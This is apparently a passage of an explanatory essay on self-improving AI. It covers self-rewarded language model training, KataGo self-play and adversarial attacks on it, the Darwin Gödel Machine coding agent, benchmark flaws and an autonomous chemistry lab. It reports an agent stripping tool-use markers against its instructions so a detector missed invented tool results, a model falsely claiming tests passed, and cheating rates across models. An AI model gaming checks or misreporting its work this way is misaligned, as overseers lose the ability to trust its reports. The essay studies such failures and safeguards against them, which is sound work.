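| Reward variety across problems | No uniform answer, but accuracy fell to chance | None |

Shafayat and colleagues tested the first four. Training on the easiest third of DAPO brought the model to about the level it reached when trained on the full set with true answers. Choosing problems by the size of the majority is easier because it needs no answer key, and it would probably leave out the problem on which the model is split 45% to 40%. But it would keep a problem on which the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time.

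A frozen copy removes the reward for giving one answer to everything, since "7" now earns a reward only where the original model voted for it. But the original model's mistakes remain in the labels. Wilson and colleagues found that frozen votes were nearly as accurate as current ones but moved the model much less toward the true answers. Shafayat and colleagues saw little difference in final accuracy, so it isn't clear how much this matters.

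*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested ways of choosing which problems should get true answers. An idealized rule that more often picked problems where the vote was wrong greatly reduced collapse. This uses the answer key efficiently, because a true answer changes nothing where the vote was already right. Some runs still collapsed when there was no penalty for moving away from the original model.

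Ding tested the last remedy in the table, a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across problems. The bonus prevented the small network from giving every problem the same answer, but other shared patterns then replaced that one. The network gave a balanced mix of confident answers unrelated to the digits.

Training with true answers doesn't guarantee stability either. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Lin in which a programming model improved and then collapsed even though its reward correctly measured success, which shows that optimization itself can cause a collapse. But in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with true answers kept improving on DAPO after the self-rewarded one had begun to fail, so the difference there came from the source of the reward.

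### Models that grade their own work

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most conversations. The 2024 paper *Self-Rewarding Language Models* instead had one model both write and judge responses, so that training could improve both skills. Chen and colleagues call it the first widely noted example of a truly recursive training loop. They also cite later work by Tan and colleagues, who found that rewards tied to confidence give too much credit to confident mistakes.

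As with self-review, grading works better on answers that are easy to check. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct. Around step 200, its verdicts became less accurate as training began to exploit their weaknesses, but they recovered, and the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. Self-grading clearly beat a confidence reward, but its success depended on how well the model judged answers. One version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of two grading prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

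*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) has a model write several solutions to each problem, check them, and train only on those it accepts. In most settings, this worked better than applying the same check only when answering test questions. The method uses no answer key, so it doesn't correct mistakes that the model's own checks miss.

Some newer systems train the judge along with the model it grades. *J-Zero* (2026) does this without any human-written training data, using pairs of responses that the system itself labels as better and worse. The researchers had a stronger outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the responses to measure the quality of the labels, not to correct them. For one of the two kinds of pair, its choice matched the system's label more than 60% of the time in every round, where chance would give 50%. Agreement at that level gives the judge something to learn from but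 leaves many doubtful labels in the training data.

Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether training the evaluator removes the circularity or only moves it. The answer depends partly on what the evaluator learns from. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), one copy of the model sees a reference solution beside each attempt, which makes errors much easier to find. A second copy learns to give the same feedback without seeing the solution. The method needs no human feedback on individual attempts, but it still relies on the reference solutions as an answer key.

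## Self-play in the game of Go

A program that learns Go from games against itself also trains on its own output, but the rules of the game decide who won. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

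AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, learned first from human games and then from playing itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo's successors learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing itself, and AlphaZero did the same for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Learning this way was faster than starting with games by human experts.

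David Wu built KataGo, a leading free Go program, on the same plan, which he explains in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a position and produces probabilities for the next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The program then tries promising moves and replies, and the network evaluates the positions they lead to. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 30%. If the search finds a strong reply to A but none to B, the program plays B, so the network and search together play better than the network alone. The program plays many games against itself in this way, then trains the network to predict the moves the search favored and the winner of each game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

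The program generates most of the information in this loop itself. It chooses the moves, its play determines which positions it reaches, and even the search's higher ranking of B depends on the network's estimates. But training moves those estimates toward the results of finished games, and the program can't change the rules that determine those results. It also can't earn a perfect score by agreeing with itself, as the model that answered "7" to everything did, because every win for one copy is a loss for the other. Fixed rules similarly determine the result when a computer checks a mathematical proof.

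The method works very well. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage in each game, worth about 18 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin chose this handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

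In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how far KataGo was from this ideal. They trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, learned from its own moves in those games, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with weak early versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

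The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

They trained another adversary against the patched version, and it found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large group that forms a loop around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the loop and captures it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the normal KataGo using 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human.

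Even with 10 million search steps per move, which would take over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. More search helps only to a degree, probably because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the loop. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

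People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone advantage. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick to beat several more top programs.

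The adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs, so its wins over KataGo don't come from playing better Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) explains that the stones the adversary leaves inside the loop have few liberties, and a person can capture them before the loop is in danger. The results go in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with the adversary beating KataGo, KataGo beating professionals, and amateurs beating the adversary.

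### Right verdicts on too few positions

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu, posting as lightvector, gave a simplified guess at the cause. To estimate whether a group is safe, the network may do something like follow its stones in every direction, adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. A loop has no ends, so the count keeps going around. Suppose a loop has 6 liberties and the stones surrounding it have 10. The loop will normally lose a race to capture, but a network that counts the loop's liberties twice gets 12 and predicts that the loop will win.

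Wu estimates that this shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even where the shortcut should fail, the loop often survives for other reasons, so training does little to correct the shortcut.

The rules would have given a correct result for any game with a loop in it, but KataGo's own play rarely produced one. The criterion and the verdicts came from outside KataGo, but its own games determined which positions were tested. The results could prove KataGo wrong, as Zenil and colleagues require, but only about those positions.

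Self-play can even reinforce a mistake. Suppose a loop does form and the opponent could capture it. If both copies of the network rate the loop as safe, the opponent plays elsewhere, the loop stays on the board, and its owner wins. The result is correct for that game, but it trains the network to overrate the position. The error is exposed only if a player makes the moves that capture the loop. Tseng and colleagues similarly suspect that a program learns too little from playing only an opponent that matches it in strength and reasoning.

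An earlier experiment added outside positions to self-play, while the rules of Go still determined who won each game. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu describes training KataGo on what many consider the hardest Go problem ever composed, from a collection dating to 1713. Earlier programs had almost completely failed on it. For a week, about 70% of KataGo's training games started from the problem or from variations on it, many of them taken from human analyses. KataGo never received the human answers, but it rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found. It also suggested new ones that would turn a 3-point win for Black into a win for White by 1 or 2 points. The experiment was informal and had no comparison run, and it wasn't certain that the new solution was right. Still, the result is good evidence that KataGo had mainly lacked practice on the right positions.

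Positions from outside don't help if they leave out the same cases, and large loops are also rare in professional games. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary Go network on a million games between strong human players. When games started from positions that already contained a loop, the adversary beat this network about 70% of the time. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

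Another program, which had learned without human games, exposed the flaw. It earned its reward by finding positions that KataGo misjudged, much as the active loop in the hidden-rule experiment looked for questions that could disprove its leading hypothesis. Useful test questions therefore don't have to come from people, but something other than the system's usual play has to choose them.

### Attempts at repair

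In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with loops to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version using only 32 steps of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it began to win again.

Tseng and colleagues continued this work with later versions of KataGo and also tested two other repairs. They trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, and they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer.

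| Program | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repairs | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
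| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New loop attack | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo's repairs made it worse, because each version faced a different adversary.

The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones when it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu notes that this rule almost never affects which move is best. Changing the rule in these positions did not change the network's predictions, so the network had not learned that the rule mattered there.

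In each of the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries but was still vulnerable to the last one. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, also beat it at 512 steps of search. At 4,096 steps that adversary won only 4% of games, so the repair provided some protection. But the repair seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original version beat the repaired one in 66% of their games.

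KataGo's usual networks are convolutional, which means they mostly combine information from neighboring points, and Wu had suggested that this might be why they misjudge large loops. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, from scratch on its own games. It had the same weakness. They concluded that convolution was not the cause and that self-play was a likely cause. However, they trained the transformer much less than KataGo, and it reached only about the level of the best humans, so a larger transformer might do better.

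The transformer also seemed to have an old weakness in a complicated opening called the "flying dagger", which came up in a game against the professional Ryan Li. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo had trained on hand-made positions to fix this weakness, but the transformer had not.

Ju and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. In games starting from the same positions with loops, it reduced the adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. But they tested it only against the old adversary, and Tseng and colleagues' results show that a defense that works against an old adversary can fail against a retrained one. KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often, but this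 doesn't show how they would do against a new adversary.

Loops are hard to cover with examples because, as Wu points out, they differ in many ways, including their size, their eyes and liberties, and whether the stones inside them are alive. Ten features with two options each would give 1,024 combinations. Training that fixed 99% of them would still leave about ten, any of which an adversary could exploit. People can usually learn the idea from a few examples. In the Go Magic interview, Wu reports that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved.

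### When rarity is a good defense

One reply is that these positions hardly ever come up in normal play, so mistakes about them hardly matter. A program's overall failure rate is

Σ (how often a kind of position comes up) × (how often the program fails on it)

If loops decide one game in 1,000, KataGo would lose only 0.1% of its games to them even if it lost every such game. Heavy training on loops could easily weaken the rest of its play enough to lose more games than that. For someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, the rarity of loops is a good reason to accept the weakness.

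It fails against an opponent who can choose the positions. Pelrine and the adversary could create a loop in almost every game, which raised the first factor from nearly zero to nearly one. KataGo's excellent record against other opponents did not reveal this weakness.

How often situations occur can also change without an opponent. A self-improving system may try strategies that its predecessors never used, and so reach situations that were rare in their training. If it searches for the options with the highest estimated value, it will tend to pick those that its evaluator overrates.

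The harm a failure causes also matters. Losing one game in 1,000 is trivial, but a self-driving car that crashed on one trip in 1,000 would be unacceptable. Even a flaw that appears once in a million uses will appear about 1,000 times in a billion.

Anyone who relies on failures being rare should therefore measure how often they occur under the conditions in which people will use the system. If a program gets through 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure, its failure rate on such cases is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply when an opponent chooses the cases. A more relevant measure then is the computing power needed to find a successful attack, though someone may later find an attack that needs less.

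## A coding agent that rewrites itself and is scored by running code

KataGo cannot change the rules that decide its games. Scoring is less secure for a program that improves by rewriting itself, because the tests are programs too and it may be able to affect them. Even so, the result of running code doesn't depend on the model's own assessment of the code.

A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which gives the model instructions, carries out its commands and decides when the work is finished. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes an agent that edits this software while the model stays the same. The agent is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes the change first and then measures whether it helped.

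### The loop

The system started with one simple agent that had two tools. One ran commands, and the other displayed files or overwrote them completely. Each cycle then went as follows:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of working agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent made this change to its own code, which produced a child.
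4. The child attempted a set of programming tasks, and the system ran tests on its solutions.
5. If the child could still edit code, it joined the archive with its score, even if it had done worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and already had four working children had a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solved only 30% but had no children had a weight of 0.12, so the system was slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. The system therefore kept exploring unpromising branches, and some of them led to better agents. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

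Zhang and colleagues used two standard sets of tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real, user-reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent doesn't see its tests, which come from the projects' own repairs. Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. To save money, the researchers gave every child 10 tasks at first, and only the promising ones attempted more, up to 200 on SWE-bench.

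The agent and o1 proposed the changes. People who had no part in the loop wrote the tasks and the tests, and running those tests determined the scores.

### What the agent gained

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. It performed about as well as the best open-source agent that people had designed at the time. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed.

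| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every change, the system could not get better at making changes, but it still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. More than half of the improvement therefore needed only a search and a good test. The rest may have come from self-improvement in the stronger sense, where a better agent makes better changes. The archive mattered more, because without it one bad change handicapped every later agent. These comparisons are not very precise, because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot. A single SWE-bench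 run took about two weeks.

The successful changes, which would be familiar to programmers, let the agent view part of a file, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best.

Some of these changes also helped in new settings. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its software scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original software. The agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by just over one percentage point. They count this as evidence that the improvements generalize, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

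### A higher score without the task

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, sometimes wrote out a made-up command and result. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 more cycles to see whether it could fix this.

The agent's software put markers in the record whenever the model used a tool. A detector looked for these markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would show that the model was imitating a tool's output. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by reducing this imitation. Another scored the full 2 after only two changes, because it had removed the markers, against its instructions, and the model could go on inventing tool results undetected.

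The agent's code ran, and the detector correctly reported that the markers were absent, but the agent had produced the record that the detector examined. In the sorting example, this would be like changing the clock instead of speeding up the program.

### Tests that the agent writes itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on tests that people had already written, but a lot of software has few of them. *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which a language model writes the tests. The model describes in plain English what each part of an existing program does, then tries to rebuild the program from the descriptions alone. Each test the rebuilt program fails may reveal something that a description left out, so the model revises that description and tries again.

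GPT-4o creates the tests by reading the original program and proposing inputs and expected results. The system runs each test on the original program and keeps only those that pass. A separate tool reports which parts of the program the tests haven't reached, and GPT-4o writes more tests until they cover 90% of the program's branches (the alternative paths it can take) or until GPT-4o stops making progress.

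Cheng and colleagues then compared this signal with others, using GPT-4o throughout. They scored every version on the same tests, which came with the original programs.

| What guided the revisions | Final tests passed |
|---|---|
| The final tests themselves | 94.8% |
| Self-written tests, 90% coverage | 93.2% |
| Self-written tests, 50% coverage | 92.6% |
| Self-written tests, 30% coverage | 87.5% |
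| The model's own judgment of the code, without running it | 73.6% |

The first row is an upper limit because that version practiced on the tests later used to score it. Self-written tests came within two points of it, and even a sparse set did much better than the model's own judgment. Still, judgment alone seems to have brought more than half of the improvement that self-written tests did, since the search began at about 41%. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably judge better.

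Cheng and colleagues explain the weakness of judgment with a theorem about corrupted feedback. They divide failed tests into informative and noisy ones, and prove that adding noisy tests to informative ones makes a successful revision less likely. But they assume that the chance of success rises with the informative part, falls with the noisy part, and is strictly lower whenever there is any noise. The conclusion does little more than restate these assumptions. We also can't learn from the theorem how noisy a model's judgment is, so the case against judgment depends on the experiment.

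### Are self-written tests outside information?

Running the original program brings in outside information, because the program's behavior doesn't depend on the model's description of it. But the model chooses what to test, so the tests can miss the same things the descriptions miss.

Suppose the original program uses a single line to decide whether a year is a leap year, and correctly treats 1900 as an ordinary year. The model overlooks the rule about centuries and writes in its description that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. It tests 2023 and 2024. Both tests run that line, so the coverage tool shows no untested code, and a program built from the wrong description passes both tests.

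Now suppose the model tests 1900 with the expected answer "leap year". The original program gives the opposite answer, so the system discards the test, even though it had just exposed the model's mistake. Elsewhere in their paper, Cheng and colleagues say instead that the original program supplies the expected answer. That would be better, because the system would keep the test for 1900 and correct the expected answer.

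Such gaps did little harm in the 20 programs that Cheng and colleagues used, since the final tests came from other people and the descriptions did nearly as well on them. The descriptions also helped outside the loop, when GPT-4o used them to add new features to existing software. It succeeded on 74.5% of the easy tasks and 51.7% of the hard ones, compared with 55.7% and 44.6% when it used the requirement documents that came with those tasks.

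Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a working program to start from. When an agent writes a new program, it has to supply the expected answers for the tests as well as the inputs. A model that gets the leap-year rule for century years wrong would write both a faulty program and a faulty test for 1900, and the program would pass.

### Loops in 2026

Several later systems changed how the agent produces and selects its proposals. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

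In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) changed the source of the verdicts. They placed small models in a simulated computer network and trained them only on actions that freed storage space. In one series, which kept all its earlier data, the first model gained 3.7 gigabytes per run, the second 17.0 and the thirteenth 23.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first round of training.

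Dodgson and colleagues require that such a signal come from outside the model, result from its actions and be hard to manipulate. They go too far in claiming that measuring storage directly makes it impossible to optimize a mere proxy. Free space may be hard to fake, but it is still a proxy for what people want from a computer, and an agent can gain space by deleting files that somebody needs.

In industry, people keep more control. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service model at the food-delivery company Keeta that learns from its own failed conversations. A stronger outside model finds the failures and writes corrections. New versions take a simulated test that checks, for example, whether a refund appears in the company's records, regardless of what the model told the customer. The cases used for learning and testing come from separate sources, and a person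 approves each release. Chen and colleagues found that most self-improving systems work similarly, with an automatic signal driving the changes and people auditing the results.

Over five rounds, the share of conversations that inspectors marked as bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, while accuracy on the simulated test rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. The corrections and the count of bad conversations came from similar inspections, so the model may partly have learned what the inspectors approve of. But customers' ratings of the model also rose, from 4.6 points below those of the system it was replacing to 1.7 points above, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

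### How a test wears out

Using a test to choose among agents can make it a poor outside check, even if nobody leaks the answers. Suppose 20 agents can each solve 30% of all programming tasks, and a loop tests them on 50 tasks and keeps the best scorer. If the results are independent, the best score will average about 42% by luck alone, 12 points above that agent's true ability. Reusing the same 50 tasks for further selection can widen the gap. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that had guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

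Answers also leak through training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that all the leading models it tested, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The tasks and their solutions are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public code.

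OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. One task's test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem, so a correct repair would fail if it used any other name. In another task, the description covered one bug but the tests checked for three.

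The two faults interact, because a model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that an equally capable model without that memory would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled an option from the software's later release notes. The tests required that option, but the problem description did not clearly specify it.

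The tasks that the audit found flawed make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent and its best one used the same model, so memorized solutions can't easily explain the gains, unless the new tools helped the model use what it had memorized. But flawed tests may have given some good agents low scores.

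OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. Others have strict tests that a model could pass by guessing or remembering what they require.

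### How often models cheat

An overused test gives misleading scores even if the agent is trying to do the task. Some agents also look for ways to pass the test without doing the task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often models exploit loopholes in 25 scenarios, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarizes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

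These rates depend heavily on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a similar test from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and the next most honest model 39%. Counts can also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the results as minimum estimates because the model can miss cases.

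Even a low rate of faked scores becomes a serious problem in a loop that selects for high scores. Suppose each change an agent makes to itself has a 0.8% chance of raising its score dishonestly. Over 80 changes, the chance of at least one faked score is 47%. If the rate is 4.1%, that chance is 96%. An agent with a faked score is then likely to rank among the best in the archive and have many descendants. Gray Swan didn't measure self-modification, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the risk adds up.

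### What the safeguards protect

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Solutions written to fit the tests | The agent remembers the answers or alters the evidence |
| Tests and records the agent can't edit | Changes to the test or the evidence | The agent finds a shortcut that the tests miss |
| Fresh tasks | Remembered answers and lucky selection | The new tests are flawed or measure the wrong thing |

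Tests stay hidden only if nothing in the loop passes on their contents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents never saw the SWE-bench tests while solving a task, but o1 was given the tests for the failed task when it proposed an improvement. Building the answers into the agent would have been an easy way to raise the score. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and the changes and found no sign of this, and the gains on other benchmarks are also evidence against it. In the experiment on invented tool use, agents gamed the score less often when the detector was hidden from them, but hiding it didn't stop the agent that removed the markers.

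That agent couldn't edit the detector, but it could edit the software that wrote the markers. A separate program that kept a record of every command where the agent couldn't change it would have defeated the trick. The refund check in CARE works this way, reading the company's simulated records instead of the model's account of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it can't modify, which could evaluate the rest and stop it. Such a part would still miss shortcuts that involve no tampering. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solve a task with information they weren't supposed to have, and gives an example from SWE-bench Verified.

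Fresh tasks guard against an agent scoring well from memory, provided that their solutions weren't already public when developers trained the model. They also show how much of a score was luck, but only until the loop uses them to choose between agents. After that, they gradually become less reliable, as the old ones did. A loop could use up fresh tasks quickly. With 200 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so confirming a gain of one or two points could take thousands of tasks. Good tasks also take a lot of work to produce, because somebody has to check that the tests accept every correct solution and reject the wrong ones. OpenAI had five engineers review each suspect task in SWE-Bench Pro, and it now recommends that experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

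## A robot laboratory that tests its own predictions

Laboratory experiments avoid some of the weaknesses of software tests, because a model cannot memorize the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and its confidence does not affect what a furnace produces. But a person or a program still has to interpret the measurements, and the interpretation can depend on the prediction being tested.

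This happened at the A-Lab, a robot laboratory that makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton University and University College London then argued that none of the compounds was new. The team has since corrected the paper.

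### From prediction to powder

The list of targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. Its calculations compare a compound's energy with the energies of the substances it could break down into, and predict that the compound is stable if none of the alternatives has a lower energy. The team looked for stable or nearly stable compounds that were missing from the main database of known crystal structures. They checked the candidates against similar calculations by Google DeepMind, removed those that would react with air, and chose targets with readily available ingredients.

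For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published recipes looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of ingredients. A second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. Software then estimated which compounds the sample contained and how much of each. If the target made up half of the sample or less, the A-Lab tried another recipe.

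The A-Lab used its failures to choose new recipes. Solids tend to react two at a time, so it kept a record of which pairs had reacted and what they formed. When it first tried to make CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, the ingredients formed two intermediate compounds that were too stable to react much further. The A-Lab switched to a route through a different intermediate, which had almost ten times as much energy left to release, and the yield rose by about 70%. Of the 353 recipes it tried in total, about 30% produced their target.

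Some failures exposed errors in the predictions. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead, a well-known compound that the calculations had rated as highly unstable. The calculations were probably wrong about LaMnO₃, which would mean La₅Mn₅O₁₆ was also less stable than predicted.

### Two crystals with almost the same pattern

A crystal repeats the same arrangement of atoms. It scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, so a scan produces a series of peaks. The spacing of the atoms determines the angles of the peaks, and their heights depend largely on how many electrons each atom has.

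Suppose a crystal contains equal numbers of two kinds of metal atom. In an ordered version they alternate like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In a disordered version each square holds one kind or the other at random. Ordering produces extra peaks, because the arrangement now repeats every two squares instead of every one. In a simple crystal with no other atoms, the strength of the extra peaks relative to the main ones is roughly

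((n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂))²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of electrons in the two kinds of atom. Magnesium and nickel ions have 10 and 26, which gives about 20%, so the extra peaks would be easy to see. The tin and antimony ions in one of the A-Lab's targets, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, have 46 electrons each, which gives zero. The real compound is more complicated, but its extra peaks are still very weak.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the calculated pattern of this ordered target was almost identical to that of a known disordered compound. They could also explain the A-Lab's measurements with the disordered compound and some tin oxide.

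The A-Lab was poorly equipped to notice this alternative. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (Peng and Zhong, 2026) points out that disorder is widespread in alloys and ceramics. But it is hard to calculate the energy of a crystal in which two elements share the same positions at random, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. An ordered version of a known disordered compound could therefore be mistaken for a new compound.

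The software that interpreted the scans also relied on the predicted structure. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the predicted structure and of known compounds containing the same elements. They then identified what a sample contained by a vote among a hundred variants of the network. Because all the variants came from the same training, their agreement was weak evidence that the right compound was among the candidates. Even if the disordered version was among them, the network had to choose between two nearly identical patterns. A second program then adjusted details such as the atomic spacing until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible.

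The interpretation of the X-ray data depended on the prediction, even though the data themselves were independent of it. The A-Lab stopped working on a target once the software reported success, so a mistake in interpretation also affected what the lab did next.

### The critique and the correction

Leeman and colleagues examined all 43 compounds the team said it had made, including two that needed human help. For 36 of them, the team had reported that the target made up most of the sample.

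| Problem | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

All but one of the 36 had at least one of these problems. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, although they were impressed that it could carry out the whole process without human intervention.

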